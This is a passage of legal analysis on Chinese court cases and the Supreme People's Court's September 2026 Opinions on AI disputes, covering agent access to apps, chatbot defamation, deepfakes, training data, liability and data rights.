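To justify the size of its claim, K's developer will need very good evidence of how many users it lost and what they were worth. In a case from Wuxi in the same SPC collection, a software company used AI to write tens of thousands of articles about inventory software, many of them naming its competitors' products. People who searched for a competitor found the articles on the company's website, next to its own software. The court found that the company had diverted customers and filled the internet with junk, and the judge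 compared this to painting advertisements on every competitor's door. The competitor that sued received 3,000 yuan, China Central Television reports, and K's developer is asking for more than 33,000 times as much.

### When the agent is the intruder

Some lawsuits also target AI agents. On 30 April 2026, a week after the Hangzhou hearing, the Guangzhou Internet Court issued an interim order against an open-source agent that operated other companies' apps for its users. *智能体第一案，判了什么* (2026), a column on the business site TMTPost, describes it as the first such order in China. The agent tapped, swiped and typed for users through a phone's accessibility service, which exists to help disabled people. The platform that sued said this bypassed its technical protections.

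The court ordered the defendant to stop offering the agent for download, stop evading the protections, and delete its tutorials and the data. The defendant argued that it should be exempt because its software was open-source and non-profit, but the court disagreed. The order was interim, so it protects the claimant during the case but does not settle who is right.

The columnist defends the order by arguing that an agent needs permission from the platform as well as the user. A platform has to check content and keep data safe, and if an agent leaks a customer's address, the customer will probably blame the platform. Yan Jianing (2026), in *AI开放接入已成全球竞争规则，AI智能体操作手机不需要平台“二次点头”*, argues the opposite. Yan cites the lecturer Liang Chenying, who says that an agent only carries out what a user has authorised on the user's own phone. On this view, requiring platforms' consent would give them a veto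 over what people do with their own devices.

Both writers cite the same American dispute. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser contains an assistant that can shop for the user, and won an injunction in March 2026. The columnist took this to mean that American and Chinese courts agreed. But an appeals court has since cancelled the injunction, as Science and Technology Daily reported in August. The assistant ran in the user's browser and sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which sent back instructions. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, so the court held that the user, rather than Perplexity, had accessed Amazon, and that Amazon was unlikely to win under the American anti-hacking law.

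That helps Yan less than it might, because the appeal depended on who had "accessed" a computer. Under Chinese competition law, the question is whether a business behaved unfairly, and supplying a tool for others to use can be unfair. In a Beijing case described in the casebook, a man named Zheng sold software that bought concert tickets faster than a person could. His customers ran it, and Zheng said he was only a seller. The court held him liable and ordered him to pay 20,000 yuan, because the software burdened the ticket platform and took tickets from other fans.

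However, the High Court's account of the same judgment also says that a court should not condemn an add-on whose main purpose is convenience if it doesn't disrupt the platform or harm its interests. An agent that orders one person's lunch is closer to such an add-on than to Zheng's software. Guiding Case No. 263 also favoured a service that moved data with the user's permission. A platform that wants to exclude an agent should therefore have to show actual harm, such as extra load or leaked data, and not merely that it never agreed to the agent's access.

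K's developer could accept either theory. The user had chosen K, and if the allegations are true, the keyboard overrode that choice without asking the user or K.

### What a formal right would have changed

Datatang had to prove that it held the recordings lawfully and that Yinmu had used them unfairly. With a property right in data, it would have had to prove only that it held the right and that Yinmu had supplied the recordings to others without permission. Yinmu could still have relied on the licence, so the parties would still have argued about credit and commercial purpose. The right would have mattered more against somebody who was not in business, such as a student who reposted the files, because competition law governs how businesses behave.

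The hard part for Douyin was proving that Yiruike had copied the model. A certificate could have shown that Douyin had a model by a certain date, but the launch dates already showed who came first, and Douyin would still have needed the experts to establish what was inside Yiruike's app. A formal right in parameters could have spared Douyin from showing that the two effects competed for the same users. It could also have let Douyin sue a company that used the copied model for something unrelated, such as printing greeting cards.

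The effect of such a right would depend largely on how the legislature drafted it. Unlike copyright, a patent generally bars a second person from independently creating the same thing. If a right in models worked like a patent, the first company with a good manga effect might be able to stop everyone else from building one, including companies that paid their own artists. The Beijing judges gave Douyin no such power, and it is hard to see why Douyin would need it.

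A certificate or a property right in data would not help K's developer, because nobody took its data. It lost users, whom no company owns. The developer has to prove what the keyboard did, that this was unfair, and how much it cost the company. The defendants presumably hold the best evidence of that cost in their records of how many people went from K to W.

Guiding Case No. 262 suggests that if they refuse to produce it, a court may take the refusal into account when setting the award. According to the Beijing casebook, the company behind the rival video app withheld its figures on views and income. The court considered this along with the app's downloads and advertising spending, and awarded 5 million yuan. That is fifty times what Datatang received, although neither claimant had a property right in its data.

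## The September 2026 rules on liability for harm done with AI

On 7 September 2026 the SPC issued its first general rules on AI disputes, the September 2026 Opinions, which took effect the same day. The Opinions have 24 articles in five parts. Articles 1 and 2 set out aims and principles, Articles 3 to 11 cover harm to people, Articles 12 to 16 cover intellectual property and data, Articles 17 to 20 cover evidence and crime, and Articles 21 to 24 cover the courts' working methods.

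The Opinions are a policy document, not a judicial interpretation, so judges must still base their judgments on a statute. According to the SPC's release, the drafters wanted to make full use of existing laws. For example, a judge who follows the rule on digital copies of the dead can base the judgment on the Civil Code article that the rule names.

### How the SPC wrote the Opinions

The SPC set up a drafting group in 2025. The group went through the courts' own databases, studied foreign legislation and rulings, and consulted local courts, companies, scholars and government departments. The SPC's adjudication committee then examined the draft word by word, according to People's Court Daily, the court's newspaper.

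The committee asked for several changes. The drafters extended Article 4 to cover digital copies of dead people. The draft had mentioned punishing crime among its general principles, but the committee wanted a firmer statement, so the drafters added Article 20. They also rewrote Article 17 to require judges to guide the parties on what to prove and to call on technical experts when the case needs them.

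These changes mostly help victims and prosecutors, but the biggest argument during drafting was about the rules' effect on industry. Shen Weixing, who heads an institute on AI and law at Tsinghua University, said in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) that many people feared the rules would hold back technology.

### Fault as the default

Suppose a restaurant translates its menu with an app, the translation leaves out the peanuts in a dish, and a tourist with an allergy ends up in hospital. Under ordinary fault liability, the tourist must show that the company behind the app was careless. If the law presumed fault, the company would have to show that it had taken proper care. Under no-fault liability, the company would have to pay however careful it had been. The Civil Code recognises all three, but presumed fault and no-fault liability apply only where a law specifically provides for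 them, as Zhao explains.

Article 3 of the Opinions applies ordinary fault liability to harm done with AI unless a statute clearly provides otherwise. This changes the law little, since Article 1165 of the Civil Code already made fault the default. But it will probably discourage judges from extending stricter rules to AI just because the technology is new or looks dangerous.

Some AI cases fall under stricter statutes. A manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defective product even if it was not at fault, and the Personal Information Protection Law presumes that a company is at fault when its handling of personal information infringes someone's rights. Claimants will therefore have good reason to present their case as one about a product or personal information if they plausibly can.

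Where fault matters, Article 3 lists what a judge should consider. The factors include the setting in which people use the system, how autonomously it works, how transparent it is, and how serious and widespread the harm could be. For developers and providers, the judge also looks at the precautions they took and what was technically possible. For users, the judge looks at how far they could foresee and control the harm.

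In the tourist's case, the setting counts against the company if it advertised the app for menus, because a missing ingredient can kill. The judge would consider whether the company had tested the app on common allergens and whether it could easily have made the app flag them. The restaurant, a user in this scheme, could hardly have foreseen one missing word in a language none of its staff reads, but it knew its customers would rely on the translation and could have asked someone to check it.

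Article 2 adds that judges should distinguish between general and specialised models, and between open and closed ones, because their makers have different degrees of control. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can quickly change it for every user. A developer that has released a model for anyone to download can't recall the copies, so blaming it for failing to fix a fault in a copy that somebody else runs would make little sense. But the developer knew before the release that it would lose control, and a judge could count that against it if the danger was obvious.

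### Faces, voices and the dead

Article 4 covers digital copies of people. Someone who uses AI to turn a person's name or likeness into a recognisable virtual figure, and then uses and publishes the figure, infringes that person's rights unless the person agreed or a law allows it. The article also covers anyone who trains software on a person's voice without consent and produces a recognisable imitation. The features it lists are those the Beijing Internet Court considered in the voice actor Yin's case.

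The wording on voices is slightly stricter, because it mentions only training and generation, while a face has to be used and made public. Read literally, making a synthetic copy of a colleague's voice would infringe the colleague's rights even if the copy was never played to anyone, but making a private copy of the colleague's face would not. The drafters may not have intended the difference, and a judge would probably award very little for a recording nobody heard.

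A person who makes a digital figure or voice behave badly or state falsehoods may also damage someone's reputation. The article protects the person copied and anyone else whose reputation suffers. If a fake video shows a famous chef accusing a rival restaurant of serving spoiled meat, both the chef and the restaurant could sue.

The rule on the dead responds to services that "revive" a dead person as a talking, moving figure. If someone makes or uses such a figure without authority and this harms the dead person's name, likeness or reputation, close relatives can sue under Article 994 of the Civil Code. That article gives the right to sue first to the spouse, children and parents.

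The Opinions are less clear about disagreements within the family. A widow might commission a talking likeness of her husband for her own use, to the distress of his parents. Article 4 forbids making the figure without authority but does not specify who can give it. The parents would also have to show that a figure only the widow sees has harmed their son's likeness or reputation. A judge might instead rely on the article's separate ban on handling a dead person's likeness in a way that offends public order and good morals, but that is a vague basis for settling a family dispute.

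### Facts that people have made public

Articles 5 and 6 both concern information that is already public. Article 5 deals with what Chinese internet users call "opening the box", digging up a stranger's private details and often posting them. For example, a person who dislikes a blogger might give an AI agent the blogger's public holiday photographs, running routes and old usernames, and ask it to work out where the blogger lives and which clinic the blogger visits, neither of which is public.

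Under Article 5, someone who uses AI in this way to pry infringes the blogger's privacy by obtaining the private information. Publishing the information or using it to harass the blogger is also an infringement. The article separately covers using AI to film, watch or listen in on people's private spaces and activities, unless they clearly agreed or a law permits it.

The purpose requirement leaves room for legitimate searches. A bank that uses AI to trace a borrower who has disappeared is not prying in the ordinary sense, though it could still break the rules on personal information. The requirement should not offer much of a defence to a person who claims only to have been curious, since looking up where a stranger lives out of curiosity is prying.

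Article 6 is more permissive about training models on public personal information. If individuals published the information themselves, or someone else published it lawfully, a developer may generally train on it within a "reasonable scope" unless the individual has clearly refused. If the training would significantly affect the individual's rights and interests, the developer must get consent as the law requires. The article covers only rights in personal information, so a developer allowed to use the personal facts in an essay may still need the author's permission to copy the essay.

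To decide what is reasonable, judges consider whether the model's function requires the information, how sensitive it is, how training might affect the person, where the person published it and what uses they could have expected. A restaurant critic who posts reviews under their own name can expect strangers to read and analyse them, so training a model on them to summarise opinions about restaurants is probably fine. Someone who describes a psychiatric illness on a patients' forum, under a username that friends recognise, has also made the information public. But this person wrote for other patients, the information is highly sensitive, and a general chatbot hardly needs it.

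The right to refuse looks weak in practice. The critic could put a notice on the reviews, but a developer may have collected them years ago, and most people never learn which companies have trained models on their posts. Article 6 does not specify how a person should refuse or what a developer must do about a model it has already trained. It does give developers some reason to offer an opt-out, because a company without one would find it harder to argue that people had a chance to object.

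The adjudication committee wanted Article 6 to make companies and courts more careful with citizens' information. The factors may help, since the statute mentions only a reasonable scope. A developer that has recorded why it collected each kind of data will find it easier to defend its collection than one that downloaded all the data it could.

### A chatbot invents a conviction

Article 7 covers harm from a generative model's output. Suppose a client tells Gao, an accountant in Chengdu with no criminal record, that a chatbot described him as having served two years in prison for embezzlement. Gao asks the chatbot about himself and gets the same story with a different date.

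Arguing with the chatbot would probably have no legal effect, since the Hangzhou court did not count Liang's objections to a chatbot as notice. Gao should write to the company that runs the service instead. His notice must include preliminary evidence of the infringement and his real identity. He could send dated screenshots of both his questions and the answers, a police certificate that he has no criminal record, and a copy of his identity card.

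Gao does not have to give a web address. A complaint about a defamatory social network post normally identifies the page so that the network can take it down, but Gao has no page to identify because the answer did not exist until someone asked the question. Sun Haoliang, a law professor, explains in *规则转译* (2026) that the SPC adapted the notice-and-takedown rule for this reason. The company now has to prevent its system from producing the answer again, rather than remove something it stores.

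After receiving the notice, the company must promptly take necessary measures, such as stopping the false content. Article 7 sets no deadline and prescribes no method. The company can't just delete a sentence from the model, which may produce the accusation in many different wordings. It could check each answer before the user sees it and block any that links Gao's name with a crime. Refusing every question about Gao would be simpler, but it would also make it harder for new clients to find Gao, a working accountant, and would block questions about everyone else with the same name. Article 7 does not rule out such crude measures, though a judge could reasonably doubt that they were "necessary".

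If the company has a filter working within a few days, it will probably owe Gao nothing under Article 7, even if his client has already left. If it ignores his letter and a second client leaves a month later after reading the same story, it has to compensate him for the harm. Gao must still prove that the client left because of the chatbot, which will be difficult unless the client confirms it.

His claim for the first client is less certain. Under Article 7, a company that fails to act is liable for "the damage caused", which could mean all the damage or only the damage that followed its failure. The narrower reading seems more natural, because the company could not have acted on a letter it had not received. It also matches Article 1195 of the Civil Code, the ordinary notice-and-takedown rule, under which a platform shares liability only for the additional harm its inaction allows.

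However, Article 7 does not make notice the only way to establish liability. Gao could argue under Article 3 that the company was at fault from the beginning, for example because it had no check on answers about criminal records. The Nanjing court found Baidu at fault over the invented conviction, apparently without relying on the lawyer's complaints. The company would reply that under Article 7 courts should be cautious about holding providers liable, and that it acted as soon as it knew.

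The second half of Article 7 covers users who deliberately provoke the harm. If a rival accountant told the chatbot to write a news report about Gao's conviction and sent it to his clients, the rival would be liable. The company would not be liable merely because its software wrote the report. But once Gao notified the company, it would have to stop the content and block the instructions that produce it. If it did not, Gao could sue both the company and the rival under Article 1195.

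To be liable, the user must have acted maliciously. A client who asked "Has Gao ever been in trouble?" and got the false story would not have done so, and Gao's claim would be against the company alone. A client who asked "Why did Gao go to prison?" would be in much the same position if they had heard a rumour and believed it. A user who repeats such a question until the chatbot produces the false story, and then posts it, would be harder to excuse.

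### An order before the trial

A false story or fake video may reach everyone the victim knows during the months a lawsuit can take. Article 8 therefore explains how courts should use the Civil Code's existing injunction to protect personality rights. The applicant needs evidence that somebody is violating these rights or is about to, and that waiting would cause harm that is difficult to repair.

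Si Yanli, deputy head of the SPC's research office, gave the example of someone whose face appears in a fabricated sexual video. *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (China Youth Daily, 2026) reports that the court could order the people who spread it to stop and the platform or the AI service to prevent further harm. The order to the platform is often more useful, because the victim may not know who made the video.

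Shen points out that the measures must fit the situation and go no further than protection requires. A court could order a platform to take down the fabricated video and block new copies. But it should hesitate to disable the platform's entire face-swapping feature, which other people may be using for harmless jokes with their friends' consent.

Gao could also apply for such an order if the company did not respond. He would have to explain why money could not make up for the damage later. That should not be too hard, because he is an accountant, and clients who read that he stole from a client are unlikely to return.

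### Prices, products and cars

Articles 9 to 11 cover consumers, products and traffic accidents. One rule concerns businesses that use algorithms to charge customers different prices for the same thing, which Chinese consumers complain about most when loyal customers pay more. The business is liable if the difference is unreasonable and harms the customer.

Suppose a travel app offers the same hotel room at the same moment to a new customer for 400 yuan and to a regular customer for 460. If the new customer used a public first-booking voucher, the difference looks reasonable, since the regular customer could once have used one too. The difference looks much worse if the app had learned that the regular customer books late and never compares prices. To find that out, the customer would need to see how the app sets its prices, but Sun notes that companies usually hold the technical records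 in AI disputes.

Another rule deals with fake celebrities who sell goods in AI-made videos. Where this amounts to fraud, courts will support a buyer's claim for punitive damages. Zhou Jiahai, who heads the SPC's research office, said that not all consumers could be expected to spot the fakes. The consumer protection law sets punitive damages for fraud at three times the price, with a minimum of 500 yuan. Someone who paid 80 yuan for vitamins because a fake doctor recommended them could therefore claim 500 yuan on top of a refund.

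According to Sun, the stricter rule on defective products applies to AI in a physical object that can directly injure people or damage property, such as a self-driving car. To decide whether such a product is defective, a judge considers its nature and purpose, how far it can learn by itself and how much control the user has. Generative AI mostly produces information, so fault liability applies. Sun writes that even for medical or financial services, the greater risk raises the standard of care but does not change the type of liability.

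The distinction works well for a car or a chatbot, but some products both act physically and give advice. A household robot might knock a pan of hot oil onto its owner, or it might tell the owner to take twice the safe dose of a medicine. The first is plainly a product liability case. The second is bad information, which would lead to fault liability if it came from an app, but the owner's lawyer will certainly point out that it came from a machine bought in a shop. On Sun's account, the claim should probably depend on how the harm happened.

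Most current car cases involve driver assistance, where the system steers or brakes but a person remains responsible for driving. If a defect in the car and a mistake by the driver together cause the same harm, the Opinions let the injured person claim against the driver and against the manufacturer or seller, according to 央视新闻's summary of the text.

The rule refers to Article 1172 of the Civil Code, under which each party pays for its own share of the harm, and the shares are equal if the court can't determine them. Suppose a driver-assistance system fails to detect a stopped lorry while the driver is reading messages, and the crash causes a passenger losses of 300,000 yuan. If the court attributes 60% of the harm to the defect, the manufacturer pays 180,000 yuan and the driver 120,000. If the court can't determine the shares, each pays 150,000. Because neither has to cover the other's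 share under this article, the passenger bears the risk that the driver has no money or insurance.

Manufacturers might try to blame drivers for trusting the system too much. The Opinions partly address this by making manufacturers and sellers liable to consumers for false or misleading advertising about a car's level of automation, performance or uses. A company that advertised its system as "self-driving" would have trouble arguing in court that buyers should have known it wasn't.

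### Proving what a machine did

A rule about fault helps only people who can prove fault, and the evidence, such as model settings, logs and training records, is usually on the company's servers. The procedural articles let courts collect or preserve evidence that a party cannot reasonably get for itself. If a company controls electronic data and refuses without good reason to produce them, the court may presume that the other side's claim is true. Gao could ask for the chatbot's logs to find out how many people had read about his conviction, and if the company refused without good reason, the judge could accept his version.

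Article 17 also directs judges to use lay assessors, forensic examiners, expert assistants and the courts' technical investigators when a case depends on how a system works. They can explain, for instance, whether a filter would have been practical. Without this help, ordinary judges would tend to believe the side whose engineer sounded more confident, because few of them could assess such questions alone.

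Some rules concern the reliability of particular evidence. Parties often store files on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. Storing a forged contract there does not make it genuine, so judges should check whether the data were authentic before they were stored, as well as whether the platform was reliable. For AI output, judges look at how the wording of the prompt influenced the answer and whether repeated tests produce consistent results.

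That affects how Gao should collect his evidence. If his screenshots show only the question "Why did Gao go to prison?", the company can argue that he suggested the accusation himself. He would do better to ask "Who is Gao?" several times, perhaps from different accounts, and save every answer. An accusation that appears in nine answers out of ten is clearly a persistent fault. If it appears in one out of fifty, he may still have a claim, but he will find it harder to show that many clients saw it.

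Lawyers and parties who use AI to prepare court documents must check that the laws and cases they cite are real, disclose that they used AI, and take responsibility for the result. These duties also apply to reports on similar cases, which parties submit to persuade a judge to follow earlier rulings. Checking is the more important duty, because a made-up law or case wastes just as much of the court's time when the use of AI is disclosed. Disclosure still helps the judge know where to look more carefully.

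A party who fabricates evidence with AI, or invents a whole dispute, may lose the case and face a fine, detention or prosecution. Article 20 covers crime more generally. *以人为本智能向善* (People's Court Daily, 2026) lists fraud, insult, defamation and offences involving personal information among the crimes committed with AI. Under Article 20, drivers also face prosecution if they switch on driver assistance, fit a device to fool the system that checks whether they are paying attention, and so cause an accident serious enough to be a crime.

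The Opinions are milder towards developers. Under Article 2, courts should be cautious when new conduct in research or application raises a question of criminal law, and should punish only what the law already defines as a crime.

The final part of the Opinions encourages early mediation with help from regulators, mediation bodies and experts. Mediation suits Gao, who mainly wants the chatbot to stop. It may suit companies even better, because a settlement creates no ruling that later claimants could cite.

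### Does the fault standard favour industry?

Fang Jianzhong, a professor at Hangzhou Dianzi University, broadly welcomes the Opinions in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* (2026). But Fang still finds it unclear what standard courts should use to judge fault, and where the exemptions for open and closed models end. Article 3 lists factors for judges to consider but not how much each should count. If a small company offers a risky medical chatbot but has taken every precaution it could afford, two careful judges could easily disagree about whether it is at fault, because the risk weighs toward fault and the precautions may weigh against it.

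The uncertainty probably hurts claimants more than companies. Gao has to prove fault, which is harder when nobody knows what fault means. The company also has a fairly clear way to protect itself under Article 7, by waiting for a notice and responding quickly. Victims therefore have to watch for false statements themselves. Gao found out only because a client told him, and many clients would have hired another accountant without saying anything. The SPC was open about its concern for industry, explaining that heavy liability at this early stage could discourage innovation.

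The drafters reply that the Civil Code requires courts to apply different liability rules in different situations, and that liability depends on fault unless a statute sets a stricter rule. This is a convincing defense of the fault rule, because a policy document can't create no-fault liability. Anyone who wants it for chatbots needs to persuade the legislature. But the reply doesn't explain why the factors are so open, since the SPC could have described typical precautions without changing the type of liability.

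The drafters also defend the notice rule by comparing AI services with online platforms, which have long had similar protection. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because a social network does not write its users' defamatory posts and can hardly read everything they upload, whereas the company behind Gao's chatbot built the system that wrote the accusation. Like a social network, though, the company does not know which of millions of statements are false, and that seems the better reason for giving it a chance to correct them.

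According to People's Court Daily, the adjudication committee took a stricter view. It insisted that companies could not take the profits without also taking responsibility, and warned that courts might apply Article 1197 of the Civil Code to AI companies that ignore obvious infringement. Under that article, a provider is jointly liable with a user if it knows or should know that the user is infringing someone's rights through its service and does nothing. Lawyers call this the "red flag" rule, and the Hangzhou court reasoned similarly about the Ultraman add-ons on Shuimu's home page.

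The Opinions contain no separate article on the red-flag rule, though the drafters discussed it in a published commentary. A judge can still apply Article 1197, because it is a statute. For example, a face-swapping service that displayed hundreds of sexual videos of well-known actresses on its front page could hardly argue that it had no duty to act until each actress complained.

The warning may help Gao less, because Article 1197 is about users who infringe, like the malicious rival. When an innocent client asks a question and the chatbot makes up the answer, no user has done anything wrong, so Gao would have to rely on ordinary fault under Article 3. His best argument would be that the company knew the same chatbot had already invented convictions for other people. He would need the company's complaint records to prove this, so the presumption against a party that withholds its data could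 help him more than the red flag rule.

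## The September 2026 rules on intellectual property and data, and what they leave open

Articles 12 to 16 of the September 2026 Opinions cover copying and unfair competition, open-source software, patents, technology contracts and data. An illustrator who finds her drawing in somebody's AI-made poster would rely on copyright, whereas Gao's claim against the chatbot company was about his reputation. On 7 September Judge Li Jian, who heads the SPC's intellectual property division, explained the rules on copying and named two copyright questions on which the court had set no rule.

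### Who answers for a copied badger

Suppose a shopkeeper asks an online service for a poster of a skating badger. The service runs on a model that another company developed, and the badger closely matches one that an illustrator published two years earlier.

None of the three can escape liability just because software drew the badger. Beijing Youth Daily's *最高法发布重要《意见》* (2026) reports that Li said each party's liability should match its control over the AI and the care it owed. Under Article 12, judges are to consider the type of AI service, the nature of the industry, the source of the training data, how much each party took part, what precautions it took and what it earned.

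Li described the source of the data in terms of who had "fed" them to the model. If the shopkeeper uploaded the illustrator's badger and asked for a variation, the shopkeeper would probably bear most of the responsibility. If the shopkeeper typed only "badger on skates", the resemblance more likely came from the developer's training data. The Ultraman cases differed similarly, since Shuimu's users supplied the pictures and Tab's members supplied only a name.

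Article 12 does not clearly settle whether a provider itself infringes copyright, as the Guangzhou court held, or only helps its users infringe, as the Hangzhou court held. Li said judges should use the factors to decide whether a party was at fault and how seriously, which sounds closer to the Hangzhou ruling. But a judge could still find that the service itself copied the badger, and use the factors only to set the damages.

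The rule for users is more definite. A user infringes copyright by generating something substantially similar to an earlier work that the user knew or should have known, unless a defence such as fair use applies. Almost any shopkeeper should recognise Ultraman, but few would recognise a badger drawn by a little-known illustrator. A shopkeeper who unknowingly generated a poster with a similar badger might have to take it down but would probably owe no damages. Printing more copies after the illustrator had written to the shop would be much harder to excuse.

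Article 12 also covers businesses that use AI to imitate other brands, advertise falsely or invent sales and reviews. Li gave the example of face-swapped popular science videos made to promote a product. Competition law already forbids most of this, so the article mainly stops businesses from blaming the software.

### Opening the training records

To sue the developer or the service, the illustrator must first present preliminary evidence, including evidence that the model produced the poster and that the two badgers are substantially similar. If the developer then denies infringement, An reports, the court should order it to produce the sources of its training data, its training records, an account of how the model operates and the scientific basis for its defence. Li said the developer must provide the scientific material only where necessary. He justified the rule by saying that AI is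 so complex and opaque that others cannot obtain this evidence, China Youth Daily reports.

Claimants in copyright cases normally have to show that the defendant had access to their work, but Li's list of what the claimant must show does not mention access. The list was not exhaustive, so a judge might still require proof of it. If judges don't, the rule will help little-known artists most, because a court can presume that a developer had access to a character as famous as Ultraman, but can hardly presume this for a little-known one like the badger.

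The developer might answer that the drawing was never in its dataset, but that is difficult to prove when the dataset holds a billion pictures. A search for the illustrator's original file would miss a cropped copy that a fan had posted elsewhere, so the developer would need software that compares the pictures themselves. A developer that deleted its dataset after training might have only a list of websites to show the court. A developer with a licence from the illustrator would have a much easier defence. Li Zonghui, the copyright scholar who proposed bulk licences, considers the source of the data an important factor in whether there is infringement at all.

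Under Article 12, a claimant can see the records only if she can first point to a similar picture, so the rule doesn't help an artist whose work went into a model but left no recognisable trace. The four illustrators suing over Trik could use it if one of Trik's pictures closely matched one of their drawings, but not if Trik had only picked up their style. Even if the records proved that a developer had trained on a claimant's drawings, she would still need a court to hold that the training was unlawful. Zhao likewise advises companies that good records will matter in litigation but won't settle the copyright questions.

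The order to produce records is also directed at developers, but the illustrator may be able to find only the service. Tab, for instance, had no training records because it used someone else's model. She could sue the developer as well, but a Chinese court would have trouble getting records from a foreign company with no business in China. A cautious service would now ask the developer for a contractual right to access the records.

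Xiao Youdan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told An that the disclosure duty was the biggest breakthrough in Article 12 because it lets courts see into the "black box" of AI. Xiao also praised the SPC for distinguishing, for the first time at the national level, between the responsibilities of developers, providers and users.

The lawyer You Yunting (2026), in *最高法AI新规给大模型训练开了口子*, expects developers to keep their training data hidden. You's argument concerns Article 6, which covers personal information, not copyright. Scraped data contain faces and voices, and the Personal Information Protection Law requires separate consent for sensitive information. You thinks the SPC would like to make training on such data lawful but cannot override the statute, so developers have a reason not to disclose what they used. They would have the same reason in a copyright case, because records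 showing that a developer had not copied a work might also show that it had collected faces without consent.

If the developer refuses to produce its records, the illustrator can rely on the presumption against a party that withholds its data. Sun regards this presumption as the way to balance the two sides' unequal access to technical information. But it may not persuade a developer to open its records. Tab had to pay only 10,000 yuan over Ultraman, and damages for the badger would probably be lower. A developer might prefer to pay that rather than reveal its records to others who might sue. The presumption puts more pressure on the developer in a case like iQiyi's, where the claimant has a large catalogue and wants the court to order the developer to stop.

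A developer could also hand over incomplete records. Fang expects courts to make more use of algorithm audits, in which an auditor examines the system itself. The auditor could test whether the model produces the badger from a plain prompt, which would be hard to explain if the drawing were not in the data.

### Free code, inventors and contracts

Article 13 covers open-source software, which developers publish under a licence that lets others use and change it. Judges should consider the licence's type and restrictions, the developers' safety measures and how much the developers disclosed, and should give the developers "appropriate" exemption from liability.

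Authors who give their code away have more protection. Suppose a student publishes a free module that sharpens blurred video, and explains what it does and how people might misuse it. A pirate site then uses it to clean up stolen films. Under Article 13, a court may find the student not liable. According to An, the drafters reasoned that such authors owe less care than a company selling the same thing, because they make no money from the licence and usually can't control what others do with the code.

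The exemption covers infringement that occurs when other people use the module. The student could hardly rely on Article 13 for their own copying, such as pasting a company's code into the module without permission.

The scope of the software exemption is also unclear. The article refers to some of the code modules needed to develop AI software. A complete image model such as Stable Diffusion consists largely of trained numbers, and a judge might not regard it as a module. If a company gave a model away but charged for running it, the drafters' point about profit would apply only in part. Xiao thinks the article clarifies a previously blurred boundary. Fang's doubts about where the exemption ends seem justified for whole models, but the student's position is now fairly safe.

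Under Article 14, an AI-related invention qualifies for patent protection if it uses technical means that follow the laws of nature to solve a technical problem and achieve a technical result. It does not qualify if it breaks the law, offends social morality or harms the public interest, or if no human made a substantive contribution. The application must also describe the invention well enough for an ordinary specialist to carry it out. An application for a system that finds cracks in bridges from photographs might not meet this requirement if the system works only with a private collection of photographs that the application barely describes.

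A person who uses AI to make an invention is the inventor if that person made a creative contribution to its substantive features. Suppose a chemist asks a model for a better battery electrolyte and it suggests 200 mixtures. If the chemist sees why most will fail, tests six and changes the proportions of one until it works, the chemist has a good claim to be the inventor. Someone who asked for "a better battery" and filed the first answer with the patent office would have a weak claim, and under the SPC's wording nobody could patent that answer. As models do more of the inventing, applicants will have more reason to exaggerate what the humans did.

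The SPC was therefore willing to define the inventor of something made with AI but not the author. One reason may be that China's patent regulations already define an inventor by creative contribution, so the SPC only had to apply that definition. It could have written a similar rule for pictures, under which the author is whoever contributed original expression. But that rule would have settled little, because the courts in Beijing and Zhangjiagang could both have accepted it and still disagreed about whether prompts are expression.

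Article 15 covers how technology contracts are carried out, according to the SPC's release. AI makes such contracts harder to judge because a model's performance depends on the data it is used on. For example, a developer might promise a hospital a model that reads 95% of X-rays correctly. The model reaches 95% on the developer's own test images but only 80% on the hospital's, which come from older machines. If the contract did not specify the test images, both sides can claim to be right. The Civil Code already provides that when research fails because of technical difficulties nobody could overcome, the parties bear the loss as they agreed, or share it reasonably if they agreed nothing. To use this rule, the developer would have to show that the older machines were such a difficulty and not something it should have asked about.

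### What Article 16 protects

Article 16 is the part of the Opinions closest to the data rights that Liu spoke of in May. People's Daily Online's *“说法”特别策划* (2026) quotes Article 16's central rule, which is that courts should protect the corresponding "data rights and interests" that an AI developer has in lawfully acquired data.

The rule lists four ways to acquire data. To train a model that predicts traffic, the navigation company from the earlier example could record speeds from its own users' phones (collection and generation) and calculate average speeds for each street from those records (derivative creation). It could also buy the delivery firm's route records, or pay for a two-year licence to use them. The list is open-ended, so a court could accept other methods, such as copying figures from a public page, as the e-commerce company did with steel prices.

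These methods can still be used unlawfully. The navigation company would have no protection for records it collected by tracking people without their consent. The test is harder to apply to a developer that has downloaded a million illustrations from the web. Whether it acquired them lawfully depends partly on whether developers may copy works for training, and the SPC set no rule on that. If the developer sued a rival for stealing the collection, the illustrators might say the developer had no right to hold it.

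The phrase "data rights and interests" is circular, because it requires courts to protect whatever rights the developer has but doesn't define them. The word "corresponding" helps a little. It suggests that protection depends on how the developer got the data, so a company with a two-year licence could not claim the records in the third year or stop the delivery firm from licensing them to others.

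The Chinese term, 权益, is also broader and vaguer than 产权, the word for property rights in the Data Twenty. It covers the interests that Beijing courts protected under competition law in Datatang's recordings and Douyin's model. Sun reads this part of the Opinions as extending the rules on copyright, trade secrets and unfair competition to the AI industry. On that reading, Article 16 confirms existing protection and adds no new right, which seems correct because the Opinions are only a policy document. If a rival scraped the navigation company's data, the company would still have to prove improper means and harm under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law.

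Copyright law applies instead if the data or the dataset qualifies as a compilation or another kind of work. People's Daily Online illustrates the article with a case that is evidently the Datatang dispute, in which the copyright claim failed for lack of originality. A radiologist who picked 2,000 unusual X-rays to train a model on difficult diagnoses would have a better claim, since another radiologist would have chosen differently. If experts wrote long sample answers to train a chatbot, each answer could itself be a work.

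A developer would rather have copyright where it can get it, because copyright also binds people who are not in business. But copyright would protect only the radiologist's selection of X-rays. A rival that took fifty of them and mixed them with thousands of others might not infringe the copyright, and the radiologist would again have to argue unfair competition.

The rule that People's Daily Online quotes treats a transfer as a lawful way to acquire data. A buyer can cite it to argue that the SPC expects developers to buy data and courts to protect what they bought. But the rule does not identify an owner or specify what the buyer acquires. If the delivery firm promised the same records exclusively to two navigation companies, the rule would not settle which of them should win. Nor does it cover a developer that paid a fair price for records without knowing that the seller had stolen them.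 Property law resolves both problems in sales of ordinary goods.

The wording also refers only to AI developers, so it might not cover the delivery firm, which may never train a model. The firm could still sue a rival under the competition statute. Article 2 encourages courts more generally to explore ways of protecting new kinds of rights and interests, but it gives judges even less guidance.

### Two questions without a rule

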